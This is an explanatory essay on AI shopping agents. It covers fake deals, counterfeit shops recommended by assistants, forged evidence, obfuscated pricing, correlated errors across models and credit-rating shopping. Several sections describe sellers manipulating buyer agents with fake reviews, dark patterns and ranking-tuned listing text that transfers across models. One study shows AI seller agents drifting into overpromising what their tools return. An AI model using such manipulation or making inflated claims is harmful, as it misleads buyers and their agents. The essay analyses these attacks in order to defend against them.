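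AI shopping agents penalize sponsored tags, which disclose that the seller paid for the placement. A seller who pays for promotion without disclosing it therefore does better than one who discloses it, which is the reverse of unraveling. Someone has to make every paying seller display the tag, because agents can't fix this by being more suspicious of tags.

In the same mock shop, a seller's agent rewrote product descriptions to suit what the shopper had asked for, and simple changes brought large gains in market share. Whether that counts as gaming depends on whether the new wording gives the buyer more information. If someone asks for a quiet fan, a seller who adds the noise level in decibels discloses a fact that the listing lacked, which is the behaviour economists hope agents will encourage. Moving "ideal for bedrooms" to the first line adds no information but may still increase sales.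 An agent that filled in the same table of facts for every product before choosing would benefit from the noise level and could ignore the bedroom claim.

Microsoft and Arizona State University published a larger simulation, Magentic Marketplace, in November 2025. As Sumsub (2025) describes it, 100 buyer agents shopped among 300 seller agents with fake money. When the buyers got a long list of search results, they took the first option that seemed good enough without looking more closely at the rest. The researchers saw this "first-proposal bias" across models. Malicious sellers also manipulated the buyers, for instance with fake reviews. The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* (2025) classes the study as background information because no real shopper lost anything. The agents ran on models from 2025 or earlier, which newer ones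 have since replaced.

First-proposal bias would weaken sellers' incentive to disclose honestly. In the earlier market with five equally common qualities, suppose every agent buys the first product with a proven quality of at least 3. A seller of quality 5 would then sell no faster than a seller of quality 3, so it would have no reason to prove that its product is better. It would do better to spend its money on answering quickly. Buyers would get an average quality of 4 when they could have had 5.

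Developers can deal with much of the effect of listing order outside the model. An agent could wait until a deadline, collect all the offers, shuffle them, choose one, and then choose again with the offers in a different order. A product that wins only when it is listed first would lose its advantage. This takes a little more computing time, and sellers can do little to counter it.

### An obviously fake deal

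Some shops advertise fake discounts, for example by quoting an earlier price that hardly anyone paid. *This New Study Shows That 15% Of Black Friday Deals Were Actually Fake* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that the company PriceLasso judged 15% of the Black Friday deals it examined in 2026 to be fake. Agents should be good at catching these, since past prices are often recorded somewhere the seller doesn't control.

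Manic (2026), in *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, reported a test in November 2026 of nine AI models over 6,156 Christmas shopping runs. In 37% of the runs, the models bought a deal that Manic calls obviously fake. Anthropic's Claude Opus was the only model that never did.

The average understates how often the other models failed because it includes Opus, which never bought the fake deal. If every model did the same number of runs, each did 684, and the eight models that could be fooled bought the fake deal about 42% of the time. If the runs were also independent, Opus's zero errors would put its true error rate below about half a percent.

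Running the same test thousands of times measures very precisely how a model responds to that test, but adds little about how it would respond to other fake deals. If most runs used the same offer, the figures show only that Opus recognises that offer. They also don't show whether it would accept a genuine bargain. An agent that refused every discount would never buy a fake one, but its owner would miss the real sales. The result is good evidence that models differ a great deal and that many current ones fall for crude tricks, but weaker evidence that any model is safe, because a seller who wants to fool agents won't choose an obvious fake.

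### When the seller writes the evidence

A careful agent checks the seller's own page against reviews, news articles and other sites that mention the shop. This works as long as the seller didn't write those as well.

In November 2026, CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* reported that scammers were using AI to make convincing copies of real shops, and that the AI agents many people would use on Black Friday often couldn't tell them from the real ones. About two weeks earlier, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, had published figures on the problem. In September 2026 it asked ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Perplexity the same shopping questions about 151 brands, including Lululemon, Birkenstock and Le Creuset. The questions included which websites are best for buying the brand, whether it ships abroad, and what its regional sites are.

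*ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, gives the fullest account of Podqi's study, which collected 6,795 answers in two rounds. About 9% of the answers contained a risky site, which Podqi defined as a shop impersonating a brand, a seller of suspected counterfeits or an abandoned web address. The rate was 15% for Perplexity, 8% for ChatGPT and 4% for Gemini.

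Landymore (2026), in *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop*, reports that when an answer linked to a risky site, the assistant recommended the site as a place to shop in 57% of cases, gave the link without comment in 34%, and warned the shopper in only 9%. Roughly one in twenty of all answers therefore recommended a risky site. ChatGPT warned most often, in 24% of its answers that linked to one.

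Answers to questions about regional shops and international delivery were more likely to include risky sites (16% did), and the assistants sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none. Perplexity described an unrelated site as the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were authentic. Risky links appeared about half as often for well-known brands as for small ones. This is consistent with the assistants relying on what the web contains, since a forger must compete with many genuine pages about a big brand but few about a small one.

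As Antipov points out, Podqi used prepared questions, so the figures don't show how many shoppers clicked a link or lost money. Podqi also sells protection against the problem it measured. The share of risky answers fell from 12% to 7% between the two rounds in the same month, so any single figure soon goes out of date. But others have found the same problem. The security company Netcraft asked four assistants about the login pages of several of the world's largest banks and retail brands. Its *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* reports malicious links in 1.7% of the 2,905 responses, though the risk is lower for brands this large.

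A Tom's Guide writer paid $150 for a swimsuit from a fake shop that ChatGPT had recommended (*I used ChatGPT to shop online*).

### Why checking against the web can make things worse

F-Secure's *Cozy sweater, cold scam* follows one such shop. The writer, who works for a security company, saw an advertisement on a news site for a green sweater with sheep on it. The shop's website had a sad story about closing down, supported by an apparently independent magazine that was really a page on the same website. When the writer described the sweater to ChatGPT, it identified the shop and repeated its claims about a retirement sale, a price of $59.99 "down from" $199 and only six sweaters left. It also mentioned some bad reviews and suggested paying by credit card.

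Forged evidence can mislead an agent that is trying to avoid fake shops. Suppose an agent considers 100 unfamiliar shops, 20 of them fake. Half of the 80 genuine shops and one of the fakes have a favorable article online. Only one of the 41 shops with an article is fake, so finding an article cuts the risk from 20% to about 2.4%. Now suppose that writing an article costs nothing and all 20 fakes have one. Then 20 of the 60 shops with an article are fake, a risk of 33%. That is higher than the 20% risk across all the shops, so an agent that still treats an article as a good sign would do better not to look for one.

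Ten favorable articles by one scammer are no better evidence than one. In 2026 Fractl, a marketing agency, invented a company to see whether AI models would recommend it. According to ConsumerAffairs' *AI can recommend fake companies just as confidently as real ones* (2026), they did so in up to 100% of test runs, though the typical rate was lower. Landymore mentions a BBC journalist who got ChatGPT to tell other users that he was a champion hot dog eater, a claim he had made up. Asking the assistant again doesn't help either. When Fractl asked the same question twice, about half of the recommended brands changed, so differing answers are normal and a match is only weak evidence.

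AI has also made fake websites easier to build. University of Virginia's *AI makes it easier to code websites, including ones that scam consumers*, a page about a February 2026 radio report, describes a copy of the website of the hair-care brand Davines with no misspellings or clumsy graphics. Netcraft had counted about 100,000 AI-generated sites posing as almost 200 brands. Charles Henderson, of the cybersecurity firm Coalfire, says the scam is not new, but it is now "cheaper to do it on a broader scale".

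Checkers have to be more accurate when fake shops are cheap to set up. In the earlier formula for when lying is profitable, *L* is close to zero for a fake shop, which loses only its website when caught. If 100 agents look at the sweater and 99 refuse it, the scammer still makes one sale of about $60 and ships nothing, which is a profit if the site and its advertising cost less than $60. A 99% detection rate would be excellent for an agent, but it is not enough to deter someone who can build another site in an afternoon.

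An agent does better with evidence that the seller can't write, such as a brand's own list of authorised shops or a business registry. The age of a web address is less useful than it seems, because scammers take over abandoned ones. TechSpot's *PSA* reports, citing the scam-checking service Ask Silver, that fake shopping sites have been turning up in AI-generated answers. Landymore adds that some of them clone the sites of well-known brands that no longer exist. Podqi counted abandoned addresses as risky because a scammer can take one over after an assistant has recommended it.

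The most useful part of ChatGPT's answer about the sweater was the advice to pay by credit card, because it doesn't depend on judging the shop correctly. If the sweater never arrives, the buyer can dispute the payment, and the scammer may lose the money. This works like the warrants in the simulated markets, with the card company holding the stake, and it needs a reliable judge just as much.

### Prices that are hard to add up

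A seller can also be entirely truthful and still profit from confusion. A contract may list every fee, but working out the total takes effort, and some buyers will get it wrong. Software often does this job well, but it makes mistakes when checking takes a lot of resources or the instructions are poor. *AI shopping agents missed better unit prices when product details were costly to inspect* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how Davood Wadi and Yu Ma of McGill University tested eight language models in a simulated shop. The models were less likely to find the lowest unit price (the price per gram, say) when the instruction was vague and the researchers charged them for looking at product details. The charge was artificial, but real agents do use computing time to look at product details.

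Ning (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Welfare*, asked in November 2026 what sellers would do about a buyer's mistakes. In the paper's simulated market, two companies sell subscriptions to a buyer run by a language model. A customer who uses the service for *T* months pays

setup fee + *T* × (base charge + markup + charge for use above a free allowance − credit for heavy users).

Each seller chooses a monthly markup of 0, 4 or 8 and one of three ways to write the contract. The first states the rules directly, the second reorders the clauses, and the third gives yearly amounts and amounts per 100 units, which the buyer has to convert. All three lead to the same total, so sellers can't lie or withhold anything. The buyer knows what each service is worth to the customer and can choose either offer or neither.

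Ning compared giving the buyer a calculator with showing it the correct total for each contract. Over 48 scenarios, the buyer with the calculator chose a best offer 84.00% of the time and the buyer with verified totals 68.57% of the time. The buyer could still choose wrongly with the totals in view because it had to weigh each total against the value of the service. When Ning gave equal weight to all 81 combinations of the sellers' choices, the calculator also left customers better off.

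Sellers, however, choose profitable offers rather than making every possible offer equally often. Ning therefore used the buyer's recorded choices to calculate each seller's profit from every combination, and looked for pricing patterns that neither seller would gain by departing from, which economists call correlated equilibria. There can be many, so Ning compared the ones that were worst for customers. The ranking then reversed, and customers gained 53.06 units with verified totals and only 32.92 with the calculator.

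A less accurate buyer can end up better off, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two sellers offer the same service, which costs them 10 to provide and is worth 20 to the customer, and each charges either 14 or 17. Buyer A always buys, but when the prices differ it picks the more expensive offer 40% of the time. Buyer B never picks the more expensive offer, but 30% of the time it mistakenly buys nothing. When the prices are equal, the sellers share the sales.

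| | Buyer A | Buyer B |
|---|---|---|
| Right choices, all price combinations equally common | 80% | 70% |
| Customer's average gain in that case | 4.65 | 3.68 |
| Seller's profit at 14, rival at 14 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Seller's profit at 17, rival at 14 | 2.8 | 0 |
| Seller's profit at 14, rival at 17 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Seller's profit at 17, rival at 17 | 3.5 | 2.45 |
| Price both sellers choose | 17 | 14 |
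| Customer's average gain at that price | 3.0 | 4.2 |

Buyer A makes fewer mistakes, but they benefit the more expensive seller, so both sellers charge 17 whatever the other does. When Buyer B makes a mistake, the sellers lose a sale at any price, so raising the price gains them nothing. Sellers' prices depend on which mistakes a buyer makes, but an accuracy score only counts how many.

Ning's result is less certain than my example. When Ning took the sellers' pricing from 32 scenarios and applied it unchanged to the other 16, verified totals kept an advantage of 25.51 units, with a 95% interval from 10.69 to 42.08. But the sellers could have earned more in the new scenarios by changing their prices, so the market wasn't in equilibrium there. When Ning redrew the scenarios at random and solved for the equilibrium each time, the advantage ranged from −13.32 to 33.77, so it could be zero or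 negative. The experiment also supplied the correct totals at no cost, but in a real market someone would have to check them. The safe conclusion is that a test on a fixed set of offers can't show which tool is better for buyers, because it leaves out how sellers respond.

### What sellers do when half their customers have help

*Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (Huang and Xiao, October 2026) reports a larger simulation that focuses on how sellers respond. In its car rental market, 200 renters and their assistants run on the language model Qwen3.8-27B, and six rental companies run on Gemma-4-31B. A company charges about $70 a day for a car that costs it $80 a day, and makes up the difference with two fees hidden in a twenty-clause contract. One is a refuelling charge of up to $15, which a renter can avoid only by driving to a pump. The other is a preselected extra package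 of up to $12, which the renter or an assistant can cancel online before a deadline.

The renters read the terms on about 83% of days but cancelled the extra package in time on only 36% of rentals. That rate rose to 97% with an assistant that could cancel for them and to 93% with one that only gave advice and reminders. Assistants also made sure that renters got a car. Without an assistant, renters ended about one day in six without a car and took taxis for $120.

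In economic theory, such assistants can raise prices for customers who don't have one. If a company earns $10 per customer in fees, and half of its customers learn to avoid them, it has to raise the daily rate by $5 to break even. Customers without an assistant then pay both the higher rate and the fees. Huang and Xiao forecast, using a simplified market in which sellers followed fixed rules, that people without assistants would pay $3.60 a day more.

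They then gave assistants to half of the renters and compared markets in which sellers could adapt with markets in which they couldn't. Assistants saved their users $13.70 a day when sellers couldn't adapt and $8.70 when they could. Of the $8.70, $5.00 came from lower bills and $3.70 from not being left without a car, a gain that sellers could hardly take back. The companies raised their daily rate by about $4.40 and recovered roughly half of their lost fee income, but they also cut the fees.

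That last response is why renters without assistants paid little extra. Across thirty simulated markets, they paid an average of $0.38 more a day, with an interval from −$0.60 to $1.30. The estimate was $1.71 more from the first ten markets and a small saving from the next twenty, so a modest extra cost remains possible, but the forecast of $3.60 looks wrong for this market. The outcome depended on how the sellers set their fees. When Huang and Xiao let the companies' pricing software set them, the fees disappeared and everyone paid a single all-inclusive price.

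This is the most encouraging result for the idea that agents make honesty profitable, since sellers gave up a hidden fee without any law requiring it. But it should be discounted heavily, because the simulated renters read contracts hundreds of times more often than real people, only 0.1% to 1% of whom open a licence agreement. Prices were also still moving up and down when the simulation ended. Nearly all the sellers earned a badge for transparency, but Huang and Xiao attribute that to the renters' reading rather than to the assistants. In another version of the test, the sellers' best defence was to obstruct cancellation. When a company accepted cancellations only by phone, assistants cancelled in time on at most 13% of rentals.

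### Whether better models will see through it

As models improve, the confusing prices that worked on them in 2025 should mostly stop working. The contract contains all the terms, so a model that makes fewer arithmetic mistakes will find the correct answer more often. If Buyer A and Buyer B made no mistakes, both sellers would charge 14. Progress could still be uneven, because sellers have reason to exploit even a buyer that makes few mistakes if those mistakes are profitable. Better arithmetic also won't help an assistant cancel when the seller accepts cancellations only by phone.

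Newer models have made mixed progress against manipulative wording and layout. Opus's record on fake deals and the newer agents' better results on simple choices both suggest improvement, but the position biases survived several model updates. One study also tested agents on 700 web tasks with dark patterns, which are page designs that push visitors into choices they didn't intend. The designs steered leading agents towards the bad outcome in over 70% of tasks, compared with 31% for people, and larger models and models that reasoned for longer were more susceptible. Perhaps models that are better at following a page's instructions are also better at following manipulative ones. Developers shouldn't assume that the next model will fix this, and shuffling the offers is a surer remedy than waiting. A trick that works on one popular model may also work on every buyer who uses that model.

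Stronger models help least against forged evidence. A stronger model can notice that a magazine sits on the shop's own website, and it can think of more places to look. But the scammer can use the same model to write the magazine, and once a fake page looks the same as a genuine one, no model can tell them apart from the text. In the example with 100 shops, an agent that reads articles perfectly faces the same 33% risk as a mediocre one. The risk falls only when the agent has access to records that sellers can't write. The gap between Gemini's 4% and Perplexity's 15% might come as much from the search behind each assistant as from the models, and these figures don't show how much each contributes.

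F-Secure's *Can AI shopping agents be trusted?* predicts that companies will run shopping agents on cheap models to save money, although newer and more expensive ones are more reliable and secure. Its prototype agent therefore runs on Claude Haiku, Anthropic's small model. The prediction is a guess, but the economics support it. Landymore notes that agents cost more to run than chatbots and that Meta offers its Muse agents for free, hoping to earn the money back from transaction fees.

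Having a weaker AI agent can cost a person money. Anthropic's *Project Deal* describes an experiment in which Claude agents haggled over participants' real belongings, from a snowboard to a bag of ping-pong balls, and struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000. In a parallel version, Anthropic secretly gave some people its best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, and others the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The people with Opus got objectively better deals.

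## Many buyers relying on the same few models

A trick that fools one popular model could mislead many buyers, because a few companies' models serve most people. Graphite estimated that ChatGPT had more than 81% of sessions across six chatbots in September 2026 (EconoTimes, *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions*, 2026). In June, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (Hale, 2026) had reported a share under half by another measure. Chatbot sessions are not purchases, but either figure would mean that many shoppers rely on one company's models. If a thousand agents make mistakes on the same claims, they do not provide a thousand independent checks on sellers.

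Suppose two checkers each miss 10% of false claims. If their errors are independent, both miss the same claim 1% of the time. If their errors have a correlation of 0.6 (0 means unrelated, 1 means always on the same claims), both miss it 6.4% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, set out the formula:

both miss = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

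Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two miss rates and *ρ* is the correlation. In the example, the probability that both checkers miss is 0.01 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.064. So the second checker catches 90% of what the first one missed if their errors are independent, but only 36% if the correlation is 0.6.

For larger groups, statisticians calculate an effective number of checkers, which is how many independent ones would give an equally reliable average:

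effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

At a correlation of *ρ* = 0.6, two checkers are equivalent to 1.25 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.67. Adding more checkers can never raise the equivalent number above 1/*ρ*.

### How often models make the same mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time on the first leaderboard and 60% on the second. If they had guessed randomly among the wrong answers, the rates would have been 13% and 33%. Twenty models that rated how well résumés fitted jobs also made similar errors.

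More accurate models made more similar mistakes. On the second leaderboard, an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy was associated with about 5.5 points more agreement on wrong answers, while being from the same company was associated with only 2.2 points more.

Newer models show the same pattern. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have been. Errors were about as correlated between judges from different companies as among three Gemini models. Some of this correlation may come from mistakes in the answer key, since accurate models will all be marked wrong when the official answer is wrong. On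 a second set of questions, about safety, the Gemini models' errors were hardly more correlated than those of small open-weight models, so more accurate models do not always have more correlated errors.

Company or model family mattered little in other tests too. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), 15 small models made rough numerical estimates. Their errors had a correlation of about 0.65, with no clear difference between pairs from the same family and pairs from different families. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. Their nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine models were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case.

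Even these correlations can understate the risk of shared errors, because they compare only two models at a time. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on the same maths problems. All 67 were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, about twice what the pairwise correlations predicted. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, but it suggests that all models get some of the same questions wrong.

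None of these tests used sellers' false claims. In the closest one, by Gorbett and colleagues, 15 open-weight models judged whether fixed statements were true. After correcting for the models' tendency to say yes too often, the researchers found that pairs of models both accepted 13.3% of the false statements. A seller who deliberately searches for false claims that several models accept should succeed more often.

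### What a shared model is worth to a dishonest seller

A seller pays once to find a false claim that fools a model, and can then use it on every buyer whose agent runs on that model. Suppose the search costs $500, each successful lie earns $20, and the seller runs a fake shop that loses nothing when an agent refuses to buy. A thousand buyers see the listing. If all their agents use one model, the claim earns $20,000. If the buyers are spread evenly over fifty models, a claim that fools only one model works on 20 buyers and earns $400, which doesn't cover the search.

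But if the same trick also fools one of the other 49 models, it earns $800 and is profitable again. Ordinary software has the same problem. One flaw exposes every computer that runs the same program, and *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) found that estimates overstate how much diversity hinders attacks when they assume that different programs have independent flaws.

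Tricks seem to transfer between models. In *Controlling Output Rankings in LLM-Based Search via Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), text tuned to raise a product's ranking with GPT-4o kept part of its effect on Gemini 2.5, Claude 4 and Grok 3. The tuning cost one to six cents per product. At six cents, a seller could tune a listing separately for fifty models for $3, so spreading buyers across models would do little to deter sellers. Getting an outright lie past a careful checker probably costs more, though nobody seems to have measured it.

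Model diversity matters more when a seller loses money if caught lying. In the earlier example, a lie earned 20 if it got through and cost 30 if someone caught it, so it was profitable only if it got past more than 60% of buyers. Suppose a trick always works on ChatGPT and never on any other model. If ChatGPT has 81% of buyers, as one estimate suggests, the lie earns an average of 0.81 × 20 − 0.19 × 30 = 10.5. If it has half of them, as the other estimate suggests, the lie loses an average of 5.

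### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

Economists and computer scientists call reliance on one shared algorithm "algorithmic monoculture". *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) showed that it can cause harm even when nobody manipulates the algorithm.

Kleinberg and Raghavan model two firms that each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm that gives both firms the same ranking. If both use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets the algorithm's second choice, whereas its own evaluator would have independently ranked the remaining candidates. They prove that, under two mild conditions, there is always some level of algorithm accuracy at which each firm does better using the algorithm whatever the other does, but together the firms hire worse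 people than they would have without it.

In one example, three candidates are worth 100, 50 and 0, and rankings follow the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings in which orders further from the truth are less likely. Each firm's own evaluator ranks the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time.

| | First hire | Second hire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
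| Both firms use their own evaluators | 71.4 | 52.7 | 124.1 |
| Both firms use the algorithm | 73.6 | 50.0 | 123.6 |

Neither firm will go back alone, because it would average 61.4 per hire instead of 61.8. The loss is small, though, and disappears if the algorithm puts the best candidate first 61% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in a similar hiring market.

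The theorem assumes that two firms want the same candidate, who can work for only one of them. It has little bearing on mass-produced goods, because if two agents pick the same kettle, the factory can make another. It fits used cars, holiday flats and plumbers with little free time much better. It also doesn't cover lying, since the candidates' values are fixed and they do nothing to influence the ranking.

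*When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) simulates a freight market in which fifty AI shippers choose among twenty carriers with limited capacity over thirty days. On the first day, up to 76% of requests went to one carrier, which was the most common first choice of the GPT, Claude and Gemini shippers alike. Then the crowded carrier's price rose, and some shippers tried cheap newcomers that had no ratings. Splitting the shippers among the three companies' models had no clear effect. Showing how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third and doubled the shippers' gains.

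### The case for sharing a checker

A shared model also raises the return on honest evidence. Suppose a battery maker can prove its product's quality with a $2,000 laboratory test and would earn $5 more per sale from agents that accept it. If a thousand buyers use the same model and it accepts the test, the test brings in $5,000. If those buyers were split evenly among fifty agents that each demanded a different test, each test would bring in only $100, and the maker would not pay for any of them. Buyers can get the same benefit without sharing a model if the fifty agents agree to accept the same test.

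When many buyers share a checker, the company behind it can also pool their complaints. Suppose the company notices the fake shop after 50 refund requests and fixes the model for everybody. The $500 trick then earns $1,000 instead of $20,000. If the thousand buyers were split evenly among fifty models whose owners didn't share reports, no owner would receive 50 complaints. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) makes a related point about hiring, that discrimination is easier to detect and correct when every decision can be traced to one algorithm. Pooling doesn't help with credence attributes, because customers who never learn that a repair was needless don't complain.

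There is some evidence that one change to the models can protect all the buyers who rely on them. In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) tuned instructions for rewriting Amazon listings so that AI models would rank them higher. Instructions that started out very different converged on a similar style, which worked on five companies' models. But when the researchers told the ranking models to flag listings that looked misleading, overt manipulation hurt the sellers who used it. The result doesn't extend to lies that look like ordinary product facts.

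Hedden and Raghavan also question whether one shared target encourages more gaming. Many checkers should favour real improvement, which raises a seller's score a little on all of them, over gaming, which raises it a lot on one. But a seller could still game one checker and give up on the rest. They suggest combining several algorithms into a single score that everyone uses, although they doubt this is practical in hiring. It would be easier in shopping, where one agent can call several models.

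### Mixing models, choosing at random and using other evidence

Hossain and colleagues tried several combinations of judges on the same 400 questions.

| Judges | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Majority vote correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 small open-weight models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| 3 Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.6 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
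| All 6 frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| 6 frontier and 5 small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Adding the small models to the six frontier ones doubled the effective number of judges, but the combined vote was still less accurate than a vote of the three best models. A vote can also be less accurate than a single good model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best model 90.5%, although at least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions.

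One well-founded objection is enough to justify a closer look, so a buyer doesn't need a majority of models to object. Errors by frontier and small models had a correlation of only 0.07. If the error rates in the table were miss rates, GPT-5.6 and another frontier model would each miss 8% of false claims, and 4.8% would get past both. If GPT-5.6 were instead paired with a small model that misses 34%, only about 3.6% would get past both, so the much weaker model is the better second checker. The small model would also object to about a third of honest claims, so the agent should treat its objection as a reason to investigate, not as a veto.

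Choosing models from different families is a cruder way to get diversity. In one comparison by Gorbett and colleagues, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. Most of the overlap came from the models' individual error rates. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, got a larger benefit from diversity by measuring how differently 38 models construct their answers to unrelated prompts. Groups of five chosen for this difference gave about a tenth fewer wrong answers by majority vote than equally capable groups.

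An agent could also pick its checker at random for each purchase. Random choice doesn't reduce the average number of misses, but the seller can't tell which model it has to fool. With five equally likely models and the same stakes of 20 and 30, a trick has to work on at least four of them to be profitable. A fake shop with nothing to lose would still profit from fooling one buyer in five.

Another easy check is to ask a model about a claim and its opposite. If a model accepts both "this bag is real leather" and "this bag is not real leather", anyone can detect the mistake without knowing what the bag is made of. Gorbett and colleagues found that this check exposed between 30% and 78% of the errors that pairs of models shared, depending on the dataset. It can't expose a model that consistently accepts the false claim and rejects the true one.

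With all these remedies, the models still read the same text. In *Toolflation* (2026), AI sellers rewrote the descriptions of software tools round after round, and AI buyers chose from the descriptions alone. The sellers had neutral instructions, but they came to promise data that their tools returned for fewer than half of the requests. A second buyer model would have read the same promises, but an agent that ran the tool a few times could have noticed the missing data.

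A record that the seller can't influence can be useful even if it isn't very accurate. Suppose an agent reading the listing misses 10% of lies, and a registry or test result misses 20% for unrelated reasons. Together they miss 2%. If two agents read the same listing, each misses 10%, and their misses have a correlation of 0.6, together they miss 6.4%.

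## Credit ratings of mortgage securities

Two independent checkers protect a buyer better than one, as long as the buyer sees both findings. If the seller chooses which finding to publish, extra checkers only give the seller more findings to choose from. This happened with American mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. The checkers were credit rating agencies, chiefly Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay. The best grade is triple-A, BBB− is nine steps, or "notches", lower, and anything below BBB− is junk.

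A bank would buy thousands of home loans, pool them, and sell slices of the income, called tranches. Losses hit the lowest tranche first, so the top one could be safe even if many of the borrowers were risky. To grade the tranches, a rating agency estimated how much the pool might lose, using the borrowers' credit scores, the size of each loan relative to the house's value, and scenarios for house prices and interest rates. If it thought the loans would lose no more than 20% even in a severe slump, it could grade the top 80% of the deal triple-A. Triple-A tranches fetched the best price, so the bank wanted as much of the deal as possible to be graded triple-A.

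The lower tranches were harder to sell. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the crisis for Congress, describes how banks pooled these tranches too and sold slices of the new pool, called collateralized debt obligations (CDOs). The agencies rated about 80% of the new tranches triple-A.

Rating the top slice of a CDO above the tranches it holds can be sound, but only if those tranches fail for unrelated reasons. Suppose a CDO holds 100 BBB tranches, each with a 5% chance of failing, and its top slice loses money only if more than 20 fail. If the failures are independent, the top slice has about a one in 50 million chance of losing money. If instead there is a 5% chance of a national fall in house prices that would make nearly all the tranches fail, the top slice loses money 5% of the time. Each BBB tranche has the same 5% risk in both cases, so the CDO's grade depends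 almost entirely on what the agency assumes about house prices.

Phil Angelides, the Commission's chairman, described Moody's record at a hearing in June 2010, in remarks that HuffPost quoted in *FCIC Testimony*. From 2000 to 2007 Moody's rated 42,625 mortgage securities triple-A. In 2006 alone it gave that rating to 9,029 of them, more than 30 every working day, worth $869 billion in total. It later downgraded 83% of that year's total. At the time of the hearing, only four American companies had a triple-A rating from Moody's. According to *The Credit Rating Crisis*, in November 2007 the agencies made more than 2,000 downgrades of complex securities, and 500 tranches had dropped by more than ten notches, enough to take a triple-A security to junk.

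### The bank paid, and could see the test in advance

Since the 1970s, issuers rather than investors have paid for credit ratings. *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (Skreta and Veldkamp, 2008) quotes Tom McGuire, a former chief of Moody's, on this arrangement: "The banks pay only if [the ratings agency] delivers the desired rating." A bank that disliked the rating could change the deal's numbers or go to a competitor.

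S&P lost a huge mortgage deal to Moody's because of S&P's criteria, according to a May 2004 S&P email published by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The Subcommittee also found that the three biggest agencies increased their yearly revenue from under $3 billion in 2002 to over $6 billion in 2007, mostly by rating complex products. Froeba (2010), a lawyer who spent ten years at Moody's, told the Commission that the company's share of one market quadrupled after it replaced the analysts.

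Banks also knew how the agencies would judge a deal, because the agencies published their criteria and gave out much of their software. An engineer could run a deal through the model, see that it fell slightly short of triple-A, and adjust the loans until it passed. In *The Big Short*, Michael Lewis gives the example of the agencies' use of a pool's average credit score. A pool in which everybody scores 615 has the same average as one in which half the borrowers score 550 and half score 680, but the second will probably lose much more, because borrowers at 550 default so often. A bank could therefore include many very weak borrowers, as long as it added enough strong ones to raise the average. The mock shops were gamed too, but there the checker had not given out its criteria.

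### The best of three honest scores

Suppose nobody cheats. Three agencies each score a security, and each score equals the true quality plus an independent, normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The issuer publishes the highest score.

How far above the truth is it, on average? Two such scores differ by 2*σ*/√π, or about 1.13*σ*, on average. The distance from the lowest of three numbers to the highest is half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, so here it averages 1.69*σ*. The errors are as likely to be high as low, so the highest score sits half that distance above the truth:

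average overstatement = 3*σ* / (2√π) ≈ 0.85*σ*.

With three honest raters, the published rating is too high by about 0.85 standard deviations, and this upward bias grows with the number of raters. The third column gives the bias when the raters' errors have a correlation of 0.6, as the AI judges' errors did in the previous section.

| Raters asked | Overstatement, independent errors | Overstatement, correlation of 0.6 |
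|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 0.36*σ* |
| 3 | 0.85*σ* | 0.54*σ* |
| 5 | 1.16*σ* | 0.74*σ* |
| 10 | 1.54*σ* | 0.97*σ* |
| 50 | 2.25*σ* | 1.42*σ* |

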